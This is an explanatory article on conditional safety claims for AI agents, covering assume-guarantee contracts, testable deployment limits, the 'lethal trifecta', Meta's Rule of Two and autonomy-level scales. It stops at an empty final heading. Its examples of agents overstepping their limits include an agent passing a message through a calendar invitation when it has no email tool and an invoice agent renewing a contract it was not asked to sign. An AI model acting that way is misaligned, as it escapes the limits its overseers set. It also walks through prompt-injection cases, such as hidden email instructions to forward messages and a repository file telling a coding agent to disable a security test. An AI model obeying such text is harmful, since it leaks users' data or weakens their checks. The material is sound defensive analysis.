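# Limits on tools, permissions and autonomy as conditions of AI agent safety claims

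## What is a conditional safety claim about an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, usually over many steps. A conditional safety claim about an agent combines a promise about what the agent will or will not do with the conditions its deployment must meet for the promise to apply. An example is "The agent will not refund more than the shop allows, provided that the shop gives it the correct limit." Software engineers have written claims of this form since at least the early 1990s. The form matters for AI agents because the company that trains a model often has no say in what the finished agent can access, how long it runs, or whether anyone checks its work.

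### The parties and the parts

The provider is the company that develops a model and makes it available to others. The integrator builds the model into an agent and decides its tools, permissions and oversight. The user is the person who gives the agent tasks. One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic provides the Claude models and also builds agents on them, such as the coding agent Claude Code, so it is both provider and integrator for those agents. When a retailer connects a Claude model to its payment system, the retailer is the integrator.

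Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, or the instructions and guardrails the model works under; the tools, such as email or expense software; and the environment, or where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. The harness is also called the scaffold. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps its state and resumes work. It separates the harness from the environment, which it defines as the world in which the task takes place. The provider trains the model, but when an outside company deploys the agent, that company largely chooses the other parts. Anthropic can only encourage its customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions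 they grant.

Expense claims show why the split matters. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy on the shared drive. Without these tools, the same model can still read a receipt but cannot file the expense, and the worst likely outcome is a misread figure that the employee can correct.

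Suppose instead that the company gives the agent access to the employee's inbox and lets it send mail without asking. One of the emails might contain a hidden instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it sends company correspondence to the stranger. The same model without tools could only write something odd on the screen if it obeyed.

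Limiting every agent to making suggestions would keep it harmless but leave the work to its user, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. An agent's authority is everything it is able and allowed to do, and both its usefulness and its risk grow with that authority. A provider that wants to call its model safe for use in agents therefore has to say how much authority those agents would have.

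### Safety cases and the words "in a given context"

Such a statement usually appears in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a set of claims and evidence intended to show that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for a long time. A safety case includes objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, which states the conditions. The paper recommends that the developer record how the system works, who can access it, which later changes the case still covers, which changes require a new case, and which uses are out of scope, such as medical diagnosis. In the paper's illustrative case, the developer allows for one year of expected improvement from better scaffolding and prompting, and must prepare a new case once improvements exceed that allowance.

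*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an older, stricter definition from the engineering literature, which requires a case that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A general-purpose model has no given application or operating environment until an integrator supplies them. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by defining "operational context" broadly, as roughly who can access the model and how, and they expect it often to mean open-ended use by many people. They also think that safety cases for more capable systems may have to be limited to specific applications, while developers have a commercial interest in keeping the scope wide. A narrower scope is easier to defend but covers fewer actual deployments.

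Feakins and colleagues also object that much recent work on frontier AI treats the safety case as a justification produced around the time of release. In established industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service. People in the field use the term "paper safety" for a document that approves a decision without scrutinizing it. Conditional claims seem especially prone to this problem, because an integrator can add a tool at any time after release and nobody may check whether the argument still applies.

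### The assume-guarantee contract

A safety case written in prose can be vague about what follows when one of its conditions fails. Computer science has an exact version of the same idea, the software contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) models the relation between two pieces of software on a courier service in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. If the calling software doesn't meet its side of the contract (the precondition), the called software, in Meyer's words, "is not bound to do anything", just as the courier owes nothing for an overweight parcel.

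Researchers extended this to whole components of a system. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes the expected behaviour of a component through pairs of assumptions and promises. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply such pairs, now usually called assume-guarantee contracts, to agents built on language models. A component M meets the contract (A, G) if

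M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

M is the agent, represented as the set of all behaviours it can produce, where a behaviour is one possible course of events in a deployment. A, the assumption, is the set of behaviours in which the agent's surroundings meet the assumed conditions. G, the guarantee, is the set of behaviours in which the agent does what the provider promised. Ā is the set of behaviours outside A. The sign ∪ merges two sets into one, and ⊆ means "lies wholly inside". The formula means that in every behaviour the agent can produce, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

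Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may issue refunds. The assumption is that a policy service, a separate program run by the shop, supplies valid authorisation information. The guarantee is that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. Suppose that the true limit is €100. Four things can happen:

| Limit the agent receives | Refund it issues | A | G | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
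| €100 (correct) | €80 | true | true | met |
| €100 (correct) | €150 | true | false | broken |
| €1,000 (wrong) | €80 | false | true | met |
| €1,000 (wrong) | €900 | false | false | met |

In the last row the shop has paid out €800 more than it allowed, and the agent has still met its contract. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states that any violation of the assumption makes the guarantee vacuous. With the wrong limit in place, the agent satisfies the contract whether it stops to query an odd figure or pays out all the money available to it. Harm does not have to follow, and none does in the third row. But the provider has promised nothing about what happens under the wrong limit, and tests run with the correct limit may not reveal much about it either.

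Under this definition, stronger assumptions also make a contract easier to meet. Meyer observed that a stronger precondition puts more of the burden on the client and makes the supplier's job easier. If no behaviour satisfies A, then Ā contains every behaviour and every agent meets the contract, however unsafe it is. Xiao and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a contract be "compatible", meaning that at least one environment could satisfy A. This requirement is weak, because one conceivable deployment is enough to meet it, even if no customer runs anything like it.

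Bensalem and colleagues propose replacing the all-or-nothing guarantees of the classical contract with ones that weaken at most in proportion to how far the assumption fails. For example, if the reported refund limit is €5 too high, the agent overpays by at most €5. This requires a way to measure the distance between behaviours, and they concede that nobody has yet built one for the kind of meanings that language models handle. If an integrator also gives the refund agent access to email, it is hard to say how far the deployment has moved from its assumptions.

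Even when a contract's assumption is true and the contract is met, the outcome can be bad. The refund agent could stay under the limit all day and still pay the wrong customers. Ciliberto and colleagues argue more generally that enforcing an agreement's clauses cannot correct an agreement whose terms are wrong.

### Joining the provider's contract to the integrator's

The promise holds only where A is true, so somebody has to make A true. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, in which M implements the contract if M yields G when run with any environment that satisfies A. For an agent, most of that environment is the integrator's deployment, so the integrator needs its own contract whose guarantee implies the provider's assumption. In the refund example, the shop must guarantee that the policy service reports the current limit.

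Bensalem and colleagues build a chain of this sort for a care-home robot. One layer of software guarantees that the robot's plan includes only authorised rooms and breaks no house rules. The next layer assumes this guarantee holds and checks whether conditions in the building allow the plan to go ahead.

The guarantees are probabilities, so we can calculate how much each party contributes. Suppose the shop supplies the correct limit in 90% of cases, and the agent respects it in 99% of those cases. Both hold in 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%, of cases, which is the highest figure the combined claim supports. If the provider improves the agent to 99.9%, the result rises only to 89.9%. Bensalem and colleagues note that when someone updates or replaces the model, the structure of the contract carries over, but the probabilities must be estimated again.

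Engineers can also work backwards from what the whole system must achieve. *Pacti* (2023) describes an operation called the quotient, which takes that requirement and the contract of the existing part and returns the specification of the missing part. Here the whole system is the shop's refund desk, the existing part is the provider's agent, and the result is a list of what the shop has to build. A good conditional claim would let an integrator write that list.

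Sometimes no deployment can satisfy the assumptions of every component. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* calls components incompatible when every possible environment violates at least one of their assumptions. For example, a provider might assume that a person approves each refund, while the shop's scheduling software assumes that the agent works through the night with nobody on duty.

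### Conditions on settings, on people and on the agent

The conditions that a provider might include in A differ a good deal in who can make them true.

Some conditions concern the integrator's configuration, meaning which tools and credentials the agent has and which parts of the network it can reach. The shop can set the payment tool to refuse any amount above €100 and check the setting later. Conditions like this are the most similar to those that computer scientists designed contracts for.

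Other conditions concern how people behave. A provider may assume that a manager reviews every refund above €50. The shop can install an approval step, a point at which a person must accept an action before the agent may take it, but it cannot ensure that the manager pays attention. Anthropic reports that when a task requires dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated prompts. The provider's assumption would then be false, but the configuration would not reveal this because the approval step would still be set up correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues add that requiring approval for every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work.

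A provider may also set a condition on the agent's own conduct, such as "provided that the agent does not split one large refund into several small ones". In the formula, M is the agent, so what the agent does belongs in G. A provider that moves it into A assumes part of what it was supposed to show. This division is not always kept in practice. Buhl and colleagues allow a safety case to assume that a safeguard resists jailbreaking (prompts crafted to get around it), and leave reviewers to judge whether such assumptions are reasonable. Ciliberto and colleagues, by contrast, argue that written instructions cannot make an agent comply, so their guarantees rest on assumptions that do not mention the agent, and separate software checks each action before it runs. They also assign each remaining assumption to the party responsible for it.

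Meyer wanted something similar for ordinary software, with exactly one party responsible for each condition. He added a rule against hidden clauses, under which a client who has met the stated obligations has no further ones. Applied to agents, this rule would stop a provider from citing an unwritten limit after an accident, but the provider could still write down limits that it expects few integrators to keep. Conditional claims have the same logical form whether most deployments satisfy their assumptions or almost none do, so telling them apart takes facts about how people build and run agents. When is a conditional safety claim about an agent informative, and when does it only move the risk to someone else?

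## Which deployment limits does a claim need to state?

A provider's conditions help an integrator only if the integrator can check whether its own deployment meets them. "Use the agent responsibly" is too vague to check, because no inspection could show that an integrator had broken it. Usable conditions cover the agent's tools, permissions, credentials, network access, approval steps, memory and run length, and the number of agents working together.

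### Starting from what the agent can do

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that compliance starts with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Most agents share the same basic design, so the design is a poor guide to risk. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes may run on identical technology, but the EU AI Act classes the first as high-risk and requires only transparency from the second. For a typical finance agent, the inventory includes actions such as reading data from invoices, matching it to purchase orders and triggering payment, and connected systems such as accounting software, email and the bank's interface.

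This advice is for the company that markets the finished agent, often the integrator. A company that only trains the model can still state the largest inventory its safety claim covers, so that each integrator can compare its own inventory with that one.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the open software security community OWASP, can help identify entries that an inventory should not contain. It names three root causes of damaging actions by agents. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the job needs, as when a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a plugin that can also delete them. Excessive permissions are rights in a connected system that the agent doesn't need, such as the right to change a database it only has to read. Excessive autonomy means that the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

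OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email, where a prompt injection makes it forward sensitive information to an attacker. The developer could prevent this with any one of three measures: a tool that only reads mail, a login with read-only rights, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every draft. The first depends on the developer's choice of tool, the second on the mail service enforcing the login's rights, and the third on the user reading each draft.

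Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It is third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) drew on expert opinion and thousands of real incidents for the new ranking.

### The limits one by one

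Tools limit what an agent can do, but they often have uses that nobody planned. Anthropic (2026), in a reply to the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. That deployment would meet the condition "no email tool", so a provider that wants to rule out messages needs conditions that cover every tool that can carry text to another person.

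Permissions determine what a tool can do inside the system it connects to. Read access creates a risk of disclosure, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a disclosure can't always be undone. Write access adds the risk that an agent will corrupt records, and delete access adds the risk that it will lose them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and the emails from a certain person. The user means only emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes all those that fit either. Permission to spend puts money at risk, and an integrator can limit both the amount and the recipients.

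An agent's credentials, the logins and keys it uses, can give a narrow tool much broader access than it appears to have. OWASP gives the example of a tool for reading one user's documents that connects through an account with access to everyone's files. Credentials can also remain valid after a task ends. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not cancel an access token that another service already holds. It recommends using short-lived credentials, each valid for one task and one resource, and storing longer-lived ones outside the text that the model processes.

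Network access affects where hostile text can come from and where stolen data can go. Anthropic calls outbound traffic the choke point for data leaving the system. An engineer can easily test a network limit by running a small program in the agent's environment that tries to reach a forbidden address.

An approval step can stop an action, but it has no effect on what the agent did earlier. If an agent reads customer records to draft a reply, it does so before anyone reviews the draft. Approval also works only if the reviewer understands the request, so OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service.

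An agent with persistent memory may save a false statement that an attacker planted in a document, or a mistaken inference of its own, and act on it long afterwards. By then, as Anthropic notes, the filters that scanned the document have already run, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted notes. Wiping the memory after each run confines such an error to one run, but it also erases anything useful the agent learned.

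The length of a run limits how much an agent can do before someone looks at the result. A cap on the number of actions is often more informative than a cap on minutes, because an agent that takes one action per second can still take 600 actions in ten minutes. OWASP treats rate limits as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it, and the same seems true of limits on run length.

When several agents work together, every other limit is ambiguous because it might apply to each agent or to the whole group. Ten agents that may each spend €500 can spend €5,000 between them. Anthropic adds that the field has not settled which permissions an agent inherits when another agent delegates a task to it, or whether the first agent should pass on its credentials. An agent is also likely to trust a report from a subordinate agent more than raw text from a website, so an instruction hidden in that text can gain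 credibility when the subordinate repeats it.

The table gives a vague and a testable wording for each limit. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Limit | Vague wording | Testable wording | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | "Provide only necessary tools." | "The agent has two tools: one reads a mailbox, one saves draft replies." | The integrator; the provider in part, from the tool calls its model makes |
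| Permissions | "Restrict access to sensitive data." | "The agent's account can read the products table and nothing else." | The database administrator |
| Credentials | "Store credentials securely." | "Each login opens one system and expires after 15 minutes." | Whoever issues the logins |
| Network access | "Avoid unnecessary internet access." | "Connections to any address except the two listed fail." | The integrator's network staff |
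| Approval steps | "Keep a human in the loop." | "The mail server holds each outgoing message until a named employee releases it." | The integrator or an auditor, from the server's log |
| Memory | "Use memory with care." | "The scaffold deletes the agent's notes and files after each run." | Whoever operates the scaffold |
| Run length | "Supervise long tasks." | "The scaffold stops the agent after 200 actions or one hour, whichever comes first." | Whoever operates the scaffold |
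| Number of agents | "Take care with multi-agent systems." | "One agent works on each task and cannot start others." | Whoever operates the scaffold |

Most of the testable wordings specify a system that blocks the action. OWASP recommends this arrangement, in which the connected system checks each request against a policy instead of letting the model decide what it may do. The mail server's log is weaker evidence than the others because it cannot show that the employee read the message.

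The provider can check few of these rows on its own. OpenAI distinguishes agents that customers run on their own infrastructure from agents that run on the provider's platform. In a customer-run deployment, the provider processes only what reaches its model, such as prompts and tool results. The provider may notice an undeclared tool when the model calls it, but cannot inspect a database account's permissions. When the provider operates the platform and the scaffold, it can enforce memory and run-length limits. Even then, OpenAI leaves the customer responsible for deciding which data the agent may access and when someone must approve its actions. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this division of responsibility, but the customer does control those settings.

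### When one tool can do almost anything

A list of permitted tools does little to limit an agent if the list includes a command line, a text interface that can run any program on the computer. Suppose a developer gives an agent a command line so that it can save its results in a file. OWASP points out that the agent can then run any other command too. It can delete files, install software, or write a program that does the job of a tool left off the list. An auditor who compares the deployment with the list will find no violation, because the command line is permitted.

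OWASP recommends a tool that can only write files. This works for an agent with a narrow job, but a coding agent has to run programs it has just written. Anthropic accepts that an agent built for open-ended work needs broad access, and says that security then depends more on other layers. The stated conditions for such an agent should therefore focus less on its tools and more on which folders the command line can open, which credentials are stored on the machine, and which addresses it can contact. OpenAI singles out the combination of a command line and unrestricted outbound traffic as a way to bypass higher-level controls.

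OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that fixes a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it does not have permission to merge the change into the product. If a file in the repository contains an instruction to disable a security test, the agent might follow it, but the repository's rules should still block the resulting change. The safety claim therefore depends on the repository's settings, which an integrator can test by submitting a forbidden change.

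### Limits that only work together

An integrator can keep to a reasonable limit on each item and still build a dangerous agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an instruction planted by an attacker, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, this attack fails, because the agent has no private data to steal, the attacker has no way to instruct it, or it cannot send the data out.

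The underlying weakness is that language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. Outbound channels are also hard to list, since even a tool that only loads images can leak data by including it in an image's web address. Willison describes a single tool, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, that had all three properties. It could open private repositories, publish proposed changes, and read public bug reports, which anyone can file.

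Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such attacks on their own products promptly by closing the outbound channel. They cannot do this when a customer combines tools from different sources, so it makes sense for a deployment condition to cover such combinations.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only external communication, so it also includes an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting a database, even if no data leaves the company.

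Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three properties, each equal to 1 if the session has the property and 0 if it does not. For an unsupervised agent, the condition is

*a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 2

A rule that an agent may have at most two of three properties allows seven of the eight possible combinations. A list of separate limits cannot express this rule. If the provider permits each property, it also permits all three together. If the provider forbids one property for every agent, only four combinations remain, and useful deployments are lost. For instance, a ban on property C, changing state or communicating externally, would exclude Meta's example of an internal coding agent that changes production systems but reads only material from trusted authors.

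The rule also depends on the limits on memory and the number of agents. A note saved in a session that read the open web can carry a hidden instruction into a later session that has private data and an outbound channel. One agent could also read web pages and send summaries to another that handles customer records and email. Each agent would satisfy the rule on its own. To close these gaps, a provider would have to count the properties across all sessions and agents that share memory or exchange messages.

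Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority adopted a version of Meta's rule in its February 2026 guidance on agents. But Meta designed the rule only to guard against the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, its memory and the paths by which data can leave. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. But no dimension covers whether the agent reads text written by strangers, so an agent that handles confidential messages from colleagues could keep the same scores after the integrator opens its mailbox to the public.

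### Worked example: an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. Staff put invoices in a folder, and the agent reads them and enters payments through the bank's interface. The model's provider claims the agent will not send money to a stranger without a person's consent, and attaches five conditions.

| Condition | How to make it testable | What it rules out |
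|---|---|---|
| Payment limit of €5,000 | The bank refuses any larger single payment from the agent's login. | Paying €50,000 on a forged or misread invoice |
| Approval for each new payee | The bank holds a payment to any account number not on the approved list until a named employee accepts it. | Paying an attacker's account without a person's decision |
| Network access to one bank interface | All other connections from the agent's machine fail. | Sending supplier records to an outside server; reading hostile web pages |
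| No memory between runs | The scaffold deletes the agent's notes and files after each run. | A false instruction in Monday's invoice affecting Tuesday's payments |
| 30-minute cap | The scaffold stops the agent after 30 minutes and cancels its bank login. | A faulty loop that makes payments all night |

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for €4,800 with a real supplier's name and a new account number. The payment limit does not stop the payment, but the approval step does if "new payee" means a new account number. If the bank compares only names, the payment goes through. The agent must also be unable to edit the approved list, or it could add the fraudster's account itself.

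This agent has all three properties in Meta's rule, because it reads documents from outsiders, has access to a bank account, and moves money. The approval step provides the supervision that Meta requires, but only for payments to new accounts. For known suppliers, the company relies on the approved list, much as Meta would let an email assistant write freely to trusted recipients. The agent could still leak data in the reference text of a payment, but only to a supplier that an employee had already approved.

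The five conditions leave other gaps. At one payment a minute, the agent could make 30 payments of €5,000 in a run, or €150,000, all to approved accounts. The company could then start another run immediately. A daily bank limit of, say, €20,000 for the whole account would cap the loss each day, regardless of the number of runs or agents. The memory condition also introduces a risk, because an agent with no record of Monday's work may pay the same invoice again on Tuesday. To prevent this, the bank's interface has to show past payments, or staff have to remove paid invoices from the folder.

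OpenAI describes a case that would satisfy all five conditions and still go wrong. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoice work can continue. The vendor and the amount are permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and the agent was not asked to sign contracts. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

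"Only pay invoices" would be a vague way to write that limit. A testable version would put a payment gateway between the agent and the bank, and have it reject any payment without the number of an invoice that staff have matched to a purchase order. The network condition would then have to name the gateway instead of the bank. The company and its bank could check all of these limits, but the model provider would have to ask them for the evidence.

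## Can autonomy levels express those limits?

An autonomy level grades how far a system acts without human involvement. Most scales base the level on what people do while the agent works, but a safety claim also depends on what the agent can reach. A provider's claim that an agent is "safe up to level 3" is therefore usually not an adequate substitute for a list of limits on tools, permissions, memory and so on, though it is much shorter.

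### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) describe the scale's two ends in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*. At level 1 a person makes and carries out every decision. At level 10 the computer acts on its own and informs the person only if it decides to.

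The best-known later scale is J3016, a standard for driving automation from SAE International, an association of automotive engineers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 one automated function helps the driver. At level 2 the car combines several functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

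SAE driving levels 3 and 4 mean little until the manufacturer states the conditions in which they apply, which SAE calls the operational design domain. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists this domain as one of three things that separate the driving levels, along with who handles advanced driving tasks and who takes over when something fails. For example, a level 4 shuttle might drive itself around one campus in dry weather, but the level 4 claim would not cover driving on a snowy motorway. In an assume-guarantee contract, the operational design domain is the assumption.

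Bensalem and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They define the domain as a certified subset of the conditions an agent could meet, and running outside it voids every guarantee that depends on it. The domain includes rules as well as physical limits. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but the hospital may forbid it at certain hours. Their design blocks any part of a plan that falls outside the domain and puts the system into a fallback state if conditions change while it is running. Most scales for AI agents have borrowed SAE's numbered levels without an equally explicit domain.

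### Five levels based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role its user plays. They keep the model, tools and computer the same throughout and give the agent one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Example from mid-2025 |
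|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work under a plan the user can edit, and the user can take over any part. | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further. | Gemini Deep Research |
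| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off. | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off. | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

Because the levels differ only in the user's role, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple one run unattended. One of their examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator and that processes sums in the background all day without supervision.

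Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same separation at ExxonMobil. They give each system one grade for what it can do, C1 to C5, and another for what the company allows it to do, A1 to A5. The capability grade limits how high the permission grade can be. One system, which finds gaps in drilling data and can start jobs to fill them, is graded C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates several agents. The company runs it at A3, under human supervision, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. This separation helps a provider attach conditions to its claims, because an integrator can restrict an agent's autonomy without switching to a weaker model.

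Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI. An L4 agent could therefore get all its approvals from a second agent, with no person involved. A provider that relies on L4 for human oversight must also state that the approver is human.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and argue, in an "autonomy case" modelled on a safety case, that it behaves at a given level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

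Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, and one operating environment. Adding a tool that can change a database could invalidate the certificate, and so could moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to reapply, though minor changes might get a quicker review. The specifications serve much the same purpose as SAE's operational design domain, and an integrator can learn more from them than from the autonomy level. The scheme suits agent developers better than model providers, because model providers usually have no finished agent to submit.

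Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user gives more help in each round until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level.

This brings capability back into a measure that was supposed to exclude it. An agent that never asks for help but fails half its tasks would not qualify as L5, even though it gives its user no more control than a reliable L5 agent does and is the agent a provider would most want to know about.

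### Scales built on other foundations

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI by the role it plays, from tool to agent. Liu and colleagues describe autonomy on this scale as central to capability and risk. Feng and colleagues object to the suggestion that powerful capabilities belong only at higher levels, since a powerful model can also work well under close direction.

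Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels into a scale from A.0 to A.5, based on how much the system depends on the person it serves. They grade the agent's effect on the world separately, because an AI adviser that recommends trades differs greatly from one that can execute trades worth millions. This second grade, efficacy, runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on the size of the agent's impact and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. They note that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

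An agent that makes bank payments is hard to place in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme because its environment is not simulated, no person has to carry out its decisions, and it handles no physical objects. They present the efficacy grades only as initial guidance and expect others to refine them.

Hasan and colleagues define their levels, AL0 to AL4, by whether the agent may carry out a task, split it into smaller tasks, start new tasks, and change how the participants work together. An AL0 agent may do none of these, and an AL1 agent may only make suggestions. An AL2 agent may also carry out assigned tasks, an AL3 agent may also split and start tasks, and an AL4 agent may also change the collaboration, including who takes part. These yes-or-no criteria are easier to check than whether a user is a "collaborator" or a "consultant".

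They treat the level as the result of three inputs:

autonomy level = *f*(task, context, collaboration pattern)

The same agent can therefore be AL3 in one project and AL1 in another. Nobody can work out the level without a description of the task and its context, so a provider can't use the level in place of that description.

### Scoring autonomy from an application's code

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy without running the agent. They inspected ten open-source applications that use AutoGen, a software framework for building agents. Five were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, and the other five were ones the researchers considered significant, such as AutoGen Studio.

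Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two are about impact: which actions the system can take, and how well its environment is closed off. Three are about oversight: whether the agents' interactions have a limit, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they do. The scores come largely from settings in the code. For example, one setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

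Eight of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for actions, which AutoGen applications usually get by letting agents run arbitrary code. Seven received the highest score for human involvement because their agents never consulted a person or did so only in limited parts of the system. Inspection also showed that one project, Composio, consistently overrode AutoGen's default of running code in a container, a closed-off environment that protects the host computer. A provider could use such inspections to find integrators that have dropped a required safeguard.

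Inspecting code requires few resources and carries no risk of the agent doing damage during the test. But it misses behaviour that appears only in use, and the framework's settings may not reveal custom tools or the access an agent gains through other systems. An application can also keep a person in the conversation while several other agents work out of sight. Some applications are platforms on which users build their own agents, so the score describes what the platform permits rather than any one deployment. Inspecting the code also cannot establish whether the person an agent consults is competent to judge the request.

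### Agents at the same level with different permissions

To use a level as a safety assumption, a provider has to be able to expect similar risks from agents that share it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, show why this fails. They keep a version of Feng's autonomy levels and add a separate scale for agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect:

| Agency level | What the agent can do |
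|---|---|
| L1 | Work only with the text it receives |
| L2 | Use safe local tools |
| L3 | Read external sources |
| L4 | Make external changes that are easy to undo |
| L5 | Make external changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final filings |

Two of their examples are highly autonomous agents whose individual actions no one approves. One scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. The other runs a procurement process from start to finish and writes to official records at every step. If each misreads a document, the first posts a misleading summary, while the second may commit its organisation to a purchase. A rule that only permits or forbids L5 treats both agents the same, so forbidding it would also exclude the first agent, which does little harm.

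A low autonomy level does not guarantee low risk either. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" that acts only when a person triggers each step but can still update a database or send a formal notice. Its autonomy is low, but a single mistaken click can have permanent effects.

Lassiter and Bent's survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also treats autonomy and interaction with the environment, including tool use, as separate dimensions. But even two scales can miss an important risk. Safin and Balta's agency scale rises with the difficulty of undoing changes, so an agent that can only read the web stays at level 3, even though it can leak private data by putting it in the web addresses it requests. An integrator reassured by the low agency level might overlook this.

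Zheng and colleagues build part of the missing information into the level. At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. They count a coding agent's changes as reversible if the repository keeps earlier versions, but they don't count an agent's commands to a chemical process as reversible. An integrator still has to judge each tool before deciding whether A3 is appropriate.

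### When the level changes during a task

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, graded 30 agents on Feng's scale and often had to give a range of levels. They place ChatGPT Agent between L2 and L4, and note that the same chat interface can answer questions at L1 and act on websites at L4. Users may not realise which requests will lead to real actions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel. The agent searches and compares prices alone, then waits for approval at the checkout. Safin and Balta say such a checkpoint moves the agent towards L4 at that step, and removing it moves the agent towards L5. If the provider reports only the highest level in the task, the agent appears to be unsupervised at payment. If the provider reports only the level at the checkout, the user can't see that the agent searches unsupervised. The user would learn much more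 from a list of the actions that require approval.

An agent's autonomy level can also differ between setup and use. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, operates at L1 to L3 while an employee designs the workflow. Staufer and colleagues rate the finished agent L5 once a change in the data can trigger it automatically. A provider would have to state which phase its claim covers.

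### Would two assessors assign the same level?

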